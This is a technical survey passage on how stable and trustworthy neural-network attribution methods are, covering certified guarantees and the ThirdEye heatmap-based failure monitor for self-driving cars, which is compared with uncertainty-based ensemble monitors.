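An input can change without changing how the model processes it. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits whose pixels ran from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that black was −1 and white was 0, and made a second network for the shifted images. It had the same weights as the first, but they adjusted the constants in its first layer to cancel the shift. Both networks gave identical outputs for corresponding images and were 98.3% accurate.

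The plain gradient and Guided Backprop produced the same heatmaps for both networks, while the gradient multiplied by the input and relevance propagation produced different ones. Integrated Gradients gave the same heatmaps when the baseline was a black image in each encoding, but different ones when the baseline was a vector of zeros. Zero represents black in the first encoding and white in the second, so the black background scores 0 in the first heatmap and the white strokes of the digit score 0 in the second. Adding SmoothGrad did not change these results, because it only averages the underlying method's output.

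Much of this problem comes from not shifting the baseline along with the input. If both shift by exactly the same amount, every term in the Integrated Gradients formula stays the same. But whoever sets the baseline has to know about the shift, and a rule like "use the darkest value" fails when the shift varies from pixel to pixel. Kindermans and colleagues point out that such errors would be harder to notice in audio or text, where people cannot easily check a heatmap by eye.

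Small random changes also affect attributions. Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly and randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, a change that is hard to see. The predicted labels stayed the same. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels remained in the top 1,000, whether the scores came from the plain gradient, DeepLIFT or Integrated Gradients.

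The heatmaps look more alike than that figure suggests. In a photograph of 50,000 pixels, two unrelated rankings would share only about 2% of their top 1,000, and neighbouring pixels can easily swap ranks. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the heatmaps, although small areas within them were sensitive to it. Software that tracks particular pixels would detect a large change that a reviewer looking at the whole picture might not notice.

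Deliberate changes to the input alter attributions more effectively than random ones. Dombrowski and colleagues showed for six methods, including Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation, that an almost invisible change to an image can produce a heatmap chosen in advance, while the predicted class stays the same and the model's output barely changes. Of the three methods that Ghorbani and colleagues tested, Integrated Gradients was the hardest to disturb with deliberate changes.

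### Baselines, steps and random sampling

The attribution can also change when the input and the model are fixed, because the user has to choose settings. In *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) compared a black baseline with a random-noise baseline on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image one by one and measured how much of the network's output remained. Less remaining output means the attribution found patches that mattered more to the network.

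| Baseline | DenseNet121 | ResNet152 |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | 23.63 | 22.87 |
| One noise image | 21.51 | 21.05 |
| Average over five noise images | 21.54 | 20.99 |

The noise baseline did 8 to 9% better than the black one. Averaging over five noise images instead of one hardly changed these results, though it made the heatmaps smoother. Goh and colleagues object to both baselines because neither resembles the images the networks were trained on. They suggest that Integrated Gradients may be fundamentally flawed because it needs a single baseline that suits every input, and such a baseline may not exist.

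Ciprián-Sánchez, Burmeister and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Integrated Gradients-Based Saliency Maps*, found a similar dependence on the baseline in a network that labels points in 3D laser scans of Paris streets as buildings, vegetation, road markings and so on. Both the heatmaps and the results of deletion tests differed between the three baselines they tried. The absolute values of the attribution scores predicted the effect of deleting points better than the signed scores did. They conclude that Integrated Gradients could find the influential points but not tell whether those points raised or lowered the output.

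However, they used only seven steps between the baseline and the input, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend at least 20, so numerical error may have contributed. For the saturating function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the score is 0.86 with seven evenly spaced points, 0.96 with 25 points and 1 with the exact integral.

Methods that involve chance can give different scores when run twice on the same input. Examples are SmoothGrad, which adds random noise, and SHAP when it samples combinations of features. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) treats each score as a distribution and estimates how far down the ranking the order of the features can be trusted. If the first three features are clearly separated but the fourth and fifth overlap, a reviewer should not rely on the order of those last two.

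### Retraining

Changing the training run can change the attributions without changing the accuracy. *RoSHAP* (2026) reports that changing the random seed, splitting the data differently or refitting the model can substantially change both the features' scores and their ranking. It proposes computing SHAP on many resampled versions of the data and favouring features whose scores are consistently large. Because the result is an average over retrained models, it does not describe the specific model that is deployed.

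*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) describes medical image classifiers that perform equally well before and after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task), but whose heatmaps highlight different parts of the image afterwards. Researchers using only one heatmap method cannot tell whether the network now uses different evidence or the method is reacting to an irrelevant change in the weights. The paper therefore argues that every claim about stability should name the attribution method used. Repeating the comparison with a second method helps only if the two methods are different enough to fail independently.

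### Disagreement between methods

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use attributions at work. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 said the methods often disagree. They count it as a disagreement when the methods pick different top features, rank them differently or give them opposite signs. All but one thought the scores could not be compared across methods.

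Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, a version of SHAP, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs around an input. They ran Integrated Gradients with 400 to 1,500 steps, so numerical error is unlikely to explain the disagreements.

On records of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with the gradient multiplied by the input. But the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients disagreed strongly, as their formulas would suggest. When the model was a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for more than one defendant.

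The disagreement was worse for a classifier of news articles. Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text, and measured the share that had the same position in two methods' rankings. For most pairs of methods, this share was below 10%. The measure is strict, because two methods can agree on which words matter and still score 0, as when one ranks four words A, B, C, D and the other ranks them D, A, B, C. The share of top words in common, regardless of position, was higher, reaching 61% for the plain gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input.

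For photographs, the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad across all pixels was 0.001 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). LIME and SHAP, which scored whole regions of the same photographs, had a correlation of 0.90. Agreement between methods therefore seems to depend heavily on the size of the features, although the two comparisons also used different methods.

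In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies, and asked which they would rely on. People chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and the gradient multiplied by the input in 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. People who choose by intuition are choosing the more plausible explanation, so they would favour one that hides a spurious cue over one that reveals it.

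Fourteen participants said they had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two used another measure, such as fidelity to the model. The sample is small, but it suggests that two reviewers of the same alarm could pick different explanations and have no agreed way to decide between them.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, by an adjustable amount. This would spare reviewers some confusion, but it would not show that the explanations are right, since two methods can agree and both be unfaithful. It also cannot help with a detector already in use.

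### One number for stability

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, combine several of these tests in the Explanation Reliability Index, or ERI. They change something that should not matter and measure the average distance between the old and new attributions, called the drift. Then

ERI = 1 / (1 + drift)

The index is 1 for an attribution that never changes and approaches 0 as the drift grows. Separate versions cover input noise, duplicated features, changes during training, shifts in the data and successive moments.

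For Integrated Gradients on a CIFAR-10 classifier, ERI was 0.992 for noise, 0.987 between training checkpoints and 0.812 for redundant features. The corresponding drifts are about 0.008, 0.013 and 0.23. The noise result can be reconciled with Ghorbani and colleagues' finding that noise replaced most of the top 1,000 pixels. They used larger images and counted pixels in a ranking, while ERI measures distances between scores, and thousands of small scores can change rank without changing much in value.

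Distances also depend on the units of the model's output. In the sensor example, the scores move from (0, 1.01) to (1.01, 0), a straight-line distance of 1.43, so the ERI is 0.41. If the detector reported the same output divided by 100, the distance would be 0.0143 and the ERI would be 0.986, even though the explanation would still have reversed. Sengupta and colleagues report that changing the distance measure left their ranking of methods almost the same. That supports using ERI to compare methods on one model, but not using 0.99 as a pass mark for every model.

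The result for redundant features also needs careful interpretation. If a network reads the same temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit and uses both, an attribution that splits the credit between them is faithful, but ERI penalises the split because it requires a single temperature score.

Sengupta and colleagues' results for brain recordings, movement sensors and electricity demand are harder to interpret. One listed drift is negative, which is impossible for an average distance, and many of the others look more like ERI scores than drifts. The method they favour has a drift of 0 on every dataset by construction.

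### Why stability is not faithfulness

Sengupta and colleagues tested a constant explanation, which gives every input the same scores. It is perfectly stable and got the maximum ERI, but a simple model built on its top features had almost no predictive power (R² of about 0, where 1 is perfect). Gradient times input had an ERI over time of only 0.21, but the model built on its top features had an R² of 0.87.

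Myana and colleagues propose Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients. At each step from the baseline to the input, the method divides the change in the output among the features using weights that depend on their squared gradients. A temperature setting controls how evenly it divides the change. They split any change in an attribution into a part that follows the change in the model's response, which a faithful method should show, and a part that comes from the weights. Their bound on the second part shrinks as the temperature rises.

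They report that the method was about 47 times more stable than the next-best one, on average over eleven image networks. Its average lead on the deletion and insertion tests was only 0.44%, so the extra stability brought almost no extra faithfulness. One possible reason is that every weight in the formula is positive, so even a feature that the model ignores gets some credit. For example, a model might return x₁ and ignore its second feature. With a baseline of (0, 0), an input of (1, 1) and a temperature of 3, the method gives the two features scores of 0.58 and 0.42, while Integrated Gradients gives 1 and 0. At a very high temperature, both features would get ½ whatever the model did, so the explanation would again be constant.

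An unstable attribution may also be correct. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that their results do not show that the attribution methods are broken. The gradients at two similar images can differ because the network itself is fragile, and each can accurately describe how the network responds at that image. In the sensor example, a slight increase in x₂ from (1.00, 1.01) raises the output, but a slight increase in x₁ does not. At (1.01, 1.00), the output rises with x₁ and not with x₂. A method that gave both inputs the same explanation would be wrong about how the output responds to small changes.

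The Shapley value would be a better guide to what happens if a sensor fails. If either reading drops to 0, the output falls by at most 0.01, because the other sensor takes over. The Shapley value reflects this redundancy by giving the sensors 0.50 and 0.51, and it barely changes when the readings swap. To find out whether a reversal in the attributions matters, an engineer can change the highlighted feature at both inputs, by the amount that matters in practice, and compare the outputs.

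### Effects on an alarm threshold

Suppose a monitor turns each attribution into a single number. In normal operation, the numbers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and before a failure the mean rises to 3. An alarm threshold of 2.33 gives false alarms in 1% of normal cases and catches 75% of failures.

Input noise widens the curve. If noise that was absent when the engineers set the threshold adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 1, false alarms rise from 1% to 5%. The engineers can restore the 1% rate by raising the threshold to 3.29, but the monitor then catches only 42% of failures. Random sampling inside the attribution method also widens the curve, and it can make the monitor flag an input on one run but not on the next.

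A new pixel encoding or baseline may instead shift every score. If scores rise by 1, false alarms increase to about 9%, which the operators would probably notice. If scores fall by 1, the monitor catches only 37% of failures, but false alarms almost disappear, so the operators could mistake the change for an improvement until something goes wrong. Using fewer steps to save time can also shift scores. With the saturating function above, a monitor with a threshold of 0.9 would flag the input with 25 points but miss it with seven.

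Retraining can change the curve's position, width and shape together, even if the detector is as accurate as before. The team would have to reset the threshold using fresh normal data, and measuring how many failures it catches would require new examples of failures, which are usually scarce. A threshold set for one attribution method can't be used for another, because their scores mean different things and often have different units. An alarm for disagreement between methods would also be of little use on text like the news articles Krishna and colleagues studied, where methods normally disagreed about the order of the top words.

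Kinks are the worst problem for monitors that track which feature ranks first or how much the heatmap has changed since the last one, as one of ThirdEye's scores does. When the two sensor readings are nearly equal, a fluctuation of 0.01 could set off such an alarm repeatedly while the plant and the detector's output stay the same. An alarm based on the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores would avoid this, because the sum is 1.01 either way. But because of completeness, the monitor could calculate this sum from the detector's outputs without computing an attribution.

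## What guarantees can be attached to an attribution?

A guarantee covers every change of a stated kind, or a stated share of those changes, while a stability test covers only the changes that somebody tried. Some guarantees apply to the model's prediction when features are added or altered, and others apply to the heatmap.

Several guarantees start from a simplified attribution. The software ranks the features by score, selects the top 25%, for example, and discards the scores. An engineer can then mask all the other features, usually by setting them to zero, and run the model on only the selected features.

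### Adding features to a selection

*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that recognises a goldfish in a photograph. The classifier still labelled the image "goldfish" when given only the quarter of it with the highest SHAP scores, but adding one more patch of the same photograph changed the label to "axolotl". The selected patches were therefore a poor explanation of the "goldfish" label.

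Xue and colleagues call a selection of features stable if adding more features never changes the prediction. Checking this directly is infeasible, because with 64 patches and 16 of them selected, there are 2⁴⁸ ways to add others, or about 280 trillion. They therefore use a weaker property, now known as hard stability, in which adding up to r features never changes the prediction, where r is called the radius. Even for a radius of 4, there are 213,053 combinations to check for each image.

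In an ordinary network, a single patch could move a class probability from 0 to 1. Engineers could in principle calculate a limit on such jumps from the network's weights, but this is intractable for large networks. Xue and colleagues instead build a new classifier whose limit they know in advance. Their method, multiplicative smoothing, makes many copies of the input, keeps each feature in a copy with probability λ, masks the rest, and averages the original classifier's outputs over the copies.

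If λ is 1/8, a newly added patch is masked again in seven eighths of the copies, and the outputs for those copies stay the same. In the remaining eighth, a class probability can change by at most 1. The average therefore changes by at most 1/8 for each added patch. The prediction changes only if the leading class falls and another class rises until they meet, and each added patch can close the gap between them by at most 2λ. The guaranteed radius is therefore

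r = (p₁ − p₂) / (2λ)

where p₁ and p₂ are the smoothed classifier's probabilities for its top two classes when it sees only the selection. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 and λ = 1/8, the formula gives 0.7/0.25 = 2.8, so the prediction survives the addition of any two patches.

The gap between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the radius cannot exceed 1/(2λ). A larger radius requires a smaller λ, which leaves the classifier with very little to look at:

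| λ | Largest possible radius | Patches left, on average, from a selection of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 8 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1/8 | 4 | 2 |

Exact averaging over independent random masks would take 2⁶⁴ runs of the classifier for 64 patches. Xue and colleagues avoid this by, in effect, giving each patch a fixed place on a dial with 64 positions and using a single random turn of the dial to decide which patches to keep. Each patch is still kept with probability λ, which is all the proof requires, but the choices now depend on one another and only 64 different masks are possible. One prediction therefore takes 64 runs, so a driving system that processes ten images a second would need 640 runs a second.

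The resulting certificate is a proof, but it applies to the smoothed classifier, which is usually less accurate than the original. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned three networks on masked inputs and found that lowering λ reduced accuracy. The drop was largest for ResNet50, a convolutional image network, and smaller for a vision transformer and for RoBERTa, a language model they used to classify the sentiment of tweets.

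The certificates are also conservative. On 250 photographs, Xue and colleagues searched for additions that would change the smoothed classifier's prediction, but the prediction often stayed the same with additions covering up to half the image. The search may have missed additions that would change it, but half an image is much more than the four patches the certificates cover.

A selection that includes every feature is perfectly stable because no features are left to add, so the radius is informative only for a small selection. SHAP tended to reach a radius of 1 with the fewest features and the plain gradient with the most, though Xue and colleagues do not consider the differences decisive.

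### Estimating how often the prediction survives

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) propose soft stability, which measures how often the prediction stays the same instead of requiring that it always does. Their stability rate is the probability that the prediction is unchanged after adding a set of up to r features, chosen at random from all such sets. An engineer can estimate this rate by sampling additions and running the original model on each one, so the method needs no smoothing.

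The number of samples follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent values between 0 and 1. Each sample counts as 1 if the prediction survives and 0 if it does not. The probability that the average of N samples differs from the true rate by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). If the engineer accepts a risk δ of such an error, then

2e^(−2Nε²) ≤ δ

−2Nε² ≤ ln(δ/2)

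N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = δ = 0.1, this is ln(20)/0.02 = 149.8, so 150 samples are enough. If the prediction survives in 141 of them, the estimate is 0.94, and the engineer can be at least 90% confident that the true rate is 0.84 or more.

The number of features does not appear in the formula, so a long document needs no more samples than a short one. Extra confidence is cheap, but extra precision is not:

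| Error ε | Risk δ | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 150 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 381 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 14,979 |

A different calculation applies if the prediction stays the same in every sample. If more than a share ε of the possible additions changed the prediction, the chance of seeing no change in N samples would be less than (1 − ε)^N. For ε = δ = 0.1, 22 samples are enough. With no change in 150 samples, one can be 90% confident that at most 1.5% of additions would change the prediction. Jin and colleagues call this certifying hard stability, but it is weaker than Xue and colleagues' proof because rare exceptions remain possible.

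The exceptions that a stability rate allows could be the cases that matter most for safety. In Jin and colleagues' image tests, the attribution selects 49 of each photograph's 196 patches. If one of the other 147 patches showed a pedestrian, and only adding that patch changed the prediction, then 147 of the 10,879 ways to add up to two patches would change it. The stability rate would be 98.6%, although the selection would not be hard stable even at a radius of 1. A test of 150 random samples would have about a 13% chance of missing the pedestrian. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a statistical certificate may be insufficient in some high-stakes settings because it does not cover the worst case.

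The experiments used image networks on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and RoBERTa on 10,653 tweets, selecting the top 25% of features each time. On photographs, LIME and SHAP gave more stable selections than gradient-based methods such as Integrated Gradients, and all of them were more stable than a random selection. On tweets, the methods were hard to tell apart. The sampled guarantees usually stayed informative for much larger additions than smoothing allows, although smoothing with λ = 1/8 was sometimes competitive for small additions to tweets.

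Jin and colleagues also found that mild smoothing, with λ of at least ½, often made predictions more stable with little loss of accuracy. They prove that smoothing improves a lower bound on the stability rate by multiplying the bound's distance from 1 by λ. With λ = ½, a bound of 0.8 becomes 0.9. The proof assumes that smoothing doesn't affect how much the score can change before the prediction flips, but smoothing may reduce that margin.

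The improvement occurs because smoothing multiplies any effect that needs k features together by λᵏ. This could harm a safety detector. If a detector's score rises by 1 only when two suspicious phrases appear together, the smoothed detector's score rises by ¼ at λ = ½ and by 1/64 at λ = 1/8, so a threshold set for the original detector would miss the combination.

The stability rate also compares each prediction with a questionable reference point, the prediction on the selection alone rather than on the full input. A toxicity filter that labels a comment "safe" whenever most of it is missing would have a high stability rate for almost any small selection from a toxic comment, as long as the additions were small too. Xue and colleagues therefore also check that the model makes the same prediction on the selection as on the full input, a property they call consistency.

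### Certifying the heatmap

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* provides a guarantee for any attribution method when the image changes slightly. It certifies that a pixel will stay in the top K% of scores, or stay outside it, for every change to the image smaller than a radius R. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

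The procedure adds random noise to 100 copies of the image, computes a heatmap for each, and marks the top K% of pixels. It certifies a pixel as important if it can conclude from the 100 copies, with 99.9% confidence, that the pixel's probability of being in the top K% is above 75%, and as unimportant if it can conclude the same about the pixel's probability of being outside the top K%. Otherwise it abstains.

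This works because a small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. A pixel that was in the top group for over 75% of the first cloud is still there for over half of the second, provided that the change is smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.674σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(0.75) is the 75th percentile of a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations above the mean. The main tests use σ = 0.15, which gives a radius of 0.10. The two larger radii tested, 0.17 and 0.22, correspond to σ of about 0.25 and 0.33 at the same 75% threshold.

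A radius of 0.10 is tiny when the change is spread over a whole photograph. A 224 × 224-pixel image with three colour channels has 150,528 values. If these run from 0 to 1, the radius allows each value to change by only 0.00026, about a fifteenth of the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. The 8-step random noise that Ghorbani and colleagues used would have a size of about 12 on such an image, 120 times the radius. The smoothed heatmap might well change little under that noise, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

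The tests cover 12 attribution methods, five ImageNet classifiers and 100 photographs. For heatmaps computed at the input pixels, a method called RISE had the largest certified fraction, followed by relevance propagation. The fraction was close to 0% for Integrated Gradients and the other gradient-based methods. A reviewer could therefore identify almost no pixels that Integrated Gradients reliably ranks in the top group.

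RISE masks random parts of the image, runs the classifier on what remains, and gives high scores to the parts that were visible when the output was high. It is stable but requires a lot of computation. Each heatmap uses 6,000 masks, so certifying 100 noisy copies takes 600,000 runs of the network. Relevance propagation needs only 100 forward and backward passes. The version tested ignores negative weights in most convolutional layers, as the gamma rule does when γ is very large. This probably helps make it stable, because contributions in those layers can't cancel and produce small denominators.

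When the threshold rose from 75% to 95%, the certified fraction fell to zero for every method, because 100 copies are too few to certify a pixel at 95%, even if the pixel is in the top group in every copy. A pixel whose true probability of being in that group is exactly 95% would be there in all 100 copies about 0.6% of the time, which is more than the permitted error of 0.1%.

A useless heatmap can also have a large certified fraction. In a second set of heatmaps, computed at each network's last spatial layer and enlarged to the size of the image, the plain gradient and Guided Backprop had the highest certified fractions on the convolutional networks, because they produced almost the same grid pattern for every image. In a test with four photographs joined together, these two methods did no better than chance at finding the photograph of the class being explained. RISE and relevance propagation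 had the best balance of certified fraction and accuracy in this test.

Two of the classifiers had recognised all 100 photographs with high confidence. Certified fractions may be lower for borderline inputs, which reviewers often have to investigate.

### Proving that some features settle the decision

Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, distinguish attribution methods, which estimate scores heuristically, from formal explanations, which identify features that logically imply the decision. If those features keep their values, no change to the others within a stated range can alter the decision. A program called a verifier proves this from the network's equations, without having to run the network on each of the infinitely many inputs covered.

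Suppose the detector with two temperature sensors raises an alarm when the higher reading exceeds 0.9. At the readings (1.00, 1.01), fixing the first at 1.00 guarantees the alarm whatever the second reads. The first sensor is therefore a complete formal explanation, and the second is too, for the same reason. Together, they show that either sensor is enough to trigger the alarm, which the Integrated Gradients scores don't reveal. But software that searches for the shortest explanation could return only one of the two.

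A simple verifier calculates the possible range of each step in turn. The detector's output is x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). With x₁ fixed at 1 and x₂ anywhere from 0 to 2, the calculation goes as follows:

- x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1.
- ReLU(x₁ − x₂) lies between 0 and 1.
- Adding the range of x₂ gives an output between 0 and 3.

The true range is 1 to 2. The verifier's range is too wide because it does not account for x₂ appearing twice. Its lower limit of 0 is below the threshold of 0.9, so the verifier cannot confirm the alarm, even though the alarm is certain. Such a verifier is sound (it never confirms a false claim) but incomplete (it fails to confirm some true ones).

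Better verifiers keep track of how the steps are related. ReLU(z) is never less than z, so the output is at least x₂ + (x₁ − x₂) = 1, which proves the alarm. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe how software carries such linear bounds through every layer of a network. Complete verifiers always reach a definite answer, but they scale less well to large networks.

### Ruling out one dangerous confusion

Some errors are much more dangerous than others. In an example from *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a network that reads traffic signs makes a more serious error if it mistakes a stop sign for a 60 km/h speed limit than if it mistakes it for a "no passing" sign. VeriX, an earlier formal method, looks for features that protect the decision against every alternative. The paper's method, ViTaX, concentrates on one alternative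 that the user names.

ViTaX uses the plain gradient to rank the pixels by how strongly each affects the dangerous class's score. It then takes as many pixels from the top of the ranking as it can while a verifier can still prove that changing them all by up to ε will not raise the dangerous class's score above the current class's. A binary search finds this cutoff in about ten verifier calls for a 784-pixel image.

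VeriX holds the selected pixels fixed and lets the others change, while ViTaX does the reverse. For a stop sign, ViTaX therefore guarantees that the network will still prefer "stop" to "60 km/h" if the selected pixels change by up to ε. As Wang and colleagues ran it, ViTaX does not rule out a switch to a third class.

The guarantee also does not cover pixels outside the list. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues kept the listed pixels and replaced others with pixels from images of the dangerous class. The network switched to that class in 3% of trials on handwritten digits and in 30% on traffic signs.

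ViTaX took an average of 12 seconds per image on a simple digit network and 47 seconds on a traffic-sign network, compared with about 12 and 26 minutes for VeriX. Wang and colleagues also tried it on more complex digit networks, averaging over ten images for each. With ε at about a tenth of the pixel range, the results were:

| Network | Parameters | Seconds per image | Pixels listed |
|---|---|---|---|
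| ResNet-Tiny | 10,738 | 58.5 | 270 |
| CNN | 15,634 | 56.9 | 476 |
| ResNet-Small | 173,850 | 60.8 | 463 |
| Inception | 490,954 | 66.7 | 125 |
| ResNet-Large | 693,802 | 63.7 | 421 |

These networks are small by current standards. A language model with 8 billion parameters is more than 11,000 times the size of the largest of them.

The results in the table also depend on a different verifier, CP-Star, which Wang and colleagues chose because exact methods work poorly on such networks. Their theorem assumes a sound and complete verifier. On a smaller digit network, the exact verifier certified 129.7 pixels on average and CP-Star certified 130.3. A sound verifier could not certify more than the exact one under the same condition on the same images. The difference is small, but it suggests that some of CP-Star's certificates may not be strict proofs.

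For a safety case, a longer list is better, because more pixels can change at once without causing the dangerous error. Wang and colleagues instead treat a shorter list as a better explanation, because it is more focused. When they roughly doubled ε, the CNN's list shrank from 476 pixels to 238. An empty list means the verifier could not rule out the error even when only the most sensitive pixel changed.

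A short list shows that the ranking put influential pixels first. The plain gradient for the dangerous class produced shorter lists than Integrated Gradients on both digits and traffic signs, and a random order produced the longest. This is consistent with Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, since the effect of changing pixels by up to ε depends on the model's behaviour near the input.

### Perfect certificates for a useless detector

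A toxicity filter that labels every comment "safe" would miss every toxic comment, yet it would satisfy the strongest possible version of each of these guarantees. Adding words never changes its prediction, so every selection of words is hard stable at any radius and has a stability rate of 1. The empty set is a formal explanation because the prediction doesn't depend on any of the words. A verifier could prove that no change to any word would raise "toxic" above "safe". The attribution scores are all zero, so their ranking never changes if the software always breaks ties in the same way.

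These guarantees can hold even when the model is wrong, because they compare its outputs and heatmaps with one another, not with the correct answer. If a network classifies a 60 km/h sign as a stop sign, ViTaX can certify that the network will keep giving "stop" the higher score when the listed pixels change, which shows that the error is robust.

Each guarantee also applies only to the neighbourhood of one input. Certifying 1,000 comments produces 1,000 guarantees, none of which covers the next comment. With δ = 0.1, up to 100 of the 1,000 estimated stability rates can be expected to fall outside their margin of error. To bound how many unsafe cases the detector misses, an engineer needs a representative sample of cases known to be unsafe. Counting how many of them the detector flags requires no attributions.

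## Has an alarm built from attribution maps predicted failures?

ThirdEye, the monitor that Stocco and colleagues built for self-driving cars, did very well in its first test in 2022. When two of the same researchers tested it again two years later, it did worse than a monitor that uses only the camera images, and much worse than an ensemble, a method that involves training several driving networks and checking whether they agree.

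### ThirdEye's first test

The first test used DAVE-2, a network from Nvidia that steers a car from camera images. In a simulator, Stocco and colleagues recorded the car leaving the road 349 times. About a third of these failures happened in rain, fog, snow or darkness, with a network trained in sunshine. The rest happened in sunshine, with networks that had deliberate faults, such as wrong labels in their training data.

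ThirdEye reduces each SmoothGrad heatmap, here averaged over 20 noisy copies of the image, to one of three scores: its average intensity, its change from the previous heatmap, or the error in reproducing it. It then takes the highest or mean score in each window of about one second. To set the threshold, it fits a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the window scores from normal driving. It raises an alarm when a window's score is above the curve's 95th percentile, so about 5% of normal windows should cause a false alarm. The test checked for alarms in windows one, two and three seconds before each failure.

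The main measure was F3, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of failures that the monitor catches):

F3 = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall)

Stocco and colleagues chose the F3 score, which gives recall more weight than precision, because a missed failure can cause a crash, while a false alarm mostly annoys the driver. A precision of 0.4 and a recall of 0.9 give an F3 of 0.8, but a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.4 give only 0.42.

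F3 penalizes false alarms only lightly when failures are common in the test data. If half of the windows came before a failure, an alarm that was always on would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F3 of 0.91. If one window in ten came before a failure, its F3 would drop to 0.53. F3 scores are therefore hard to compare between tests with different shares of failures.

When ThirdEye used the highest score in each window, two versions reached an F3 of 85 out of 100. The version that measured change had a precision of 44% and a recall of 99%, and the version that measured reproduction error had 44% and 96%. The version that measured average intensity had an F3 of 83. Using the mean score instead lowered the results to between 47 and 61. All six versions were tested on the same failures, so the best results may slightly overstate ThirdEye's performance.

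The comparison was with SelfOracle, an earlier monitor that uses only the camera images. SelfOracle trains a network to compress and reproduce images from normal driving, and raises an alarm when the network reproduces a new image badly. It had a precision of 31%, a recall of 86% and an F3 score of 57.

That 57 may be too low. For the most extreme weather and lighting, the results list an F3 of 33 for SelfOracle, but the listed precision of 23% and recall of 87% work out to 68. The published F3 is an average over several conditions, so it need not match exactly, but the same 33 also appears for the version of SelfOracle that used mean scores, which had a precision of 17% and a recall of 71%, so it could be a copying error. If the 33 were replaced with 68, SelfOracle's overall F3 would be about 69, and ThirdEye's lead would shrink from 28 points to 16.

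The 5% false-alarm rate would be a bigger problem on the road than in the test. With one-second windows, there would be a false alarm every 20 seconds, or 180 an hour. Even if the car left the road once an hour, only about 1 alarm in 180 would be real. ThirdEye reached 44% precision only because the test contained so many failures.

### Why the alarm may have worked

Stocco and colleagues expected heatmaps to become dimmer and more scattered before a failure, as the network lost track of the lane. But ThirdEye raises an alarm when a heatmap's score exceeds a threshold, so a dim heatmap would not trigger the version that scores average intensity. That version still caught 89% of failures, so it probably worked for a different reason than the one given.

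The score for change has a similar problem. According to its formula, ThirdEye subtracts the previous heatmap from the new one, pixel by pixel, and averages the differences. Suppose a heatmap has two pixels, one on the lane and one on the sky, and their values go from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.8. The differences are −0.6 and +0.6, which average to zero, although the network's attention has apparently moved from the lane to the sky. The software may use absolute values, because a Gamma distribution has no negative values. If it takes them only after averaging, the score here is still zero.

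Both scores may therefore mostly measure how strongly the steering angle reacts to small changes anywhere in the image. This sensitivity could well rise before a failure, and a monitor could use it without identifying which pixels were responsible, so good recall is not evidence that the heatmaps are faithful.

### The second test

Andrea Stocco and Paolo Tonella, who had both worked on ThirdEye, tested it again with Ruben Grewal in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*. They used the same simulator and sources of failures, this time with 265 failures. They compared ThirdEye and SelfOracle with two ways of estimating the driving network's uncertainty.

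In an ensemble, engineers train several copies of a network from different random starting points and run all of them on each image. The score is the variance of the networks' steering angles. It is low if five networks all steer between 2 and 4 degrees to the right, and high if some steer left and others right. The other method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network many times with random neurons switched off and measures how much its answers vary.

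On average over all conditions and warning times, the monitors scored as follows:

| Monitor | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 24 | 88 | 66 |
| SelfOracle | 60 | 79 | 75 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 37 | 92 | 76 |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 78 | 94 | 90 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 96 | 94 | 94 |

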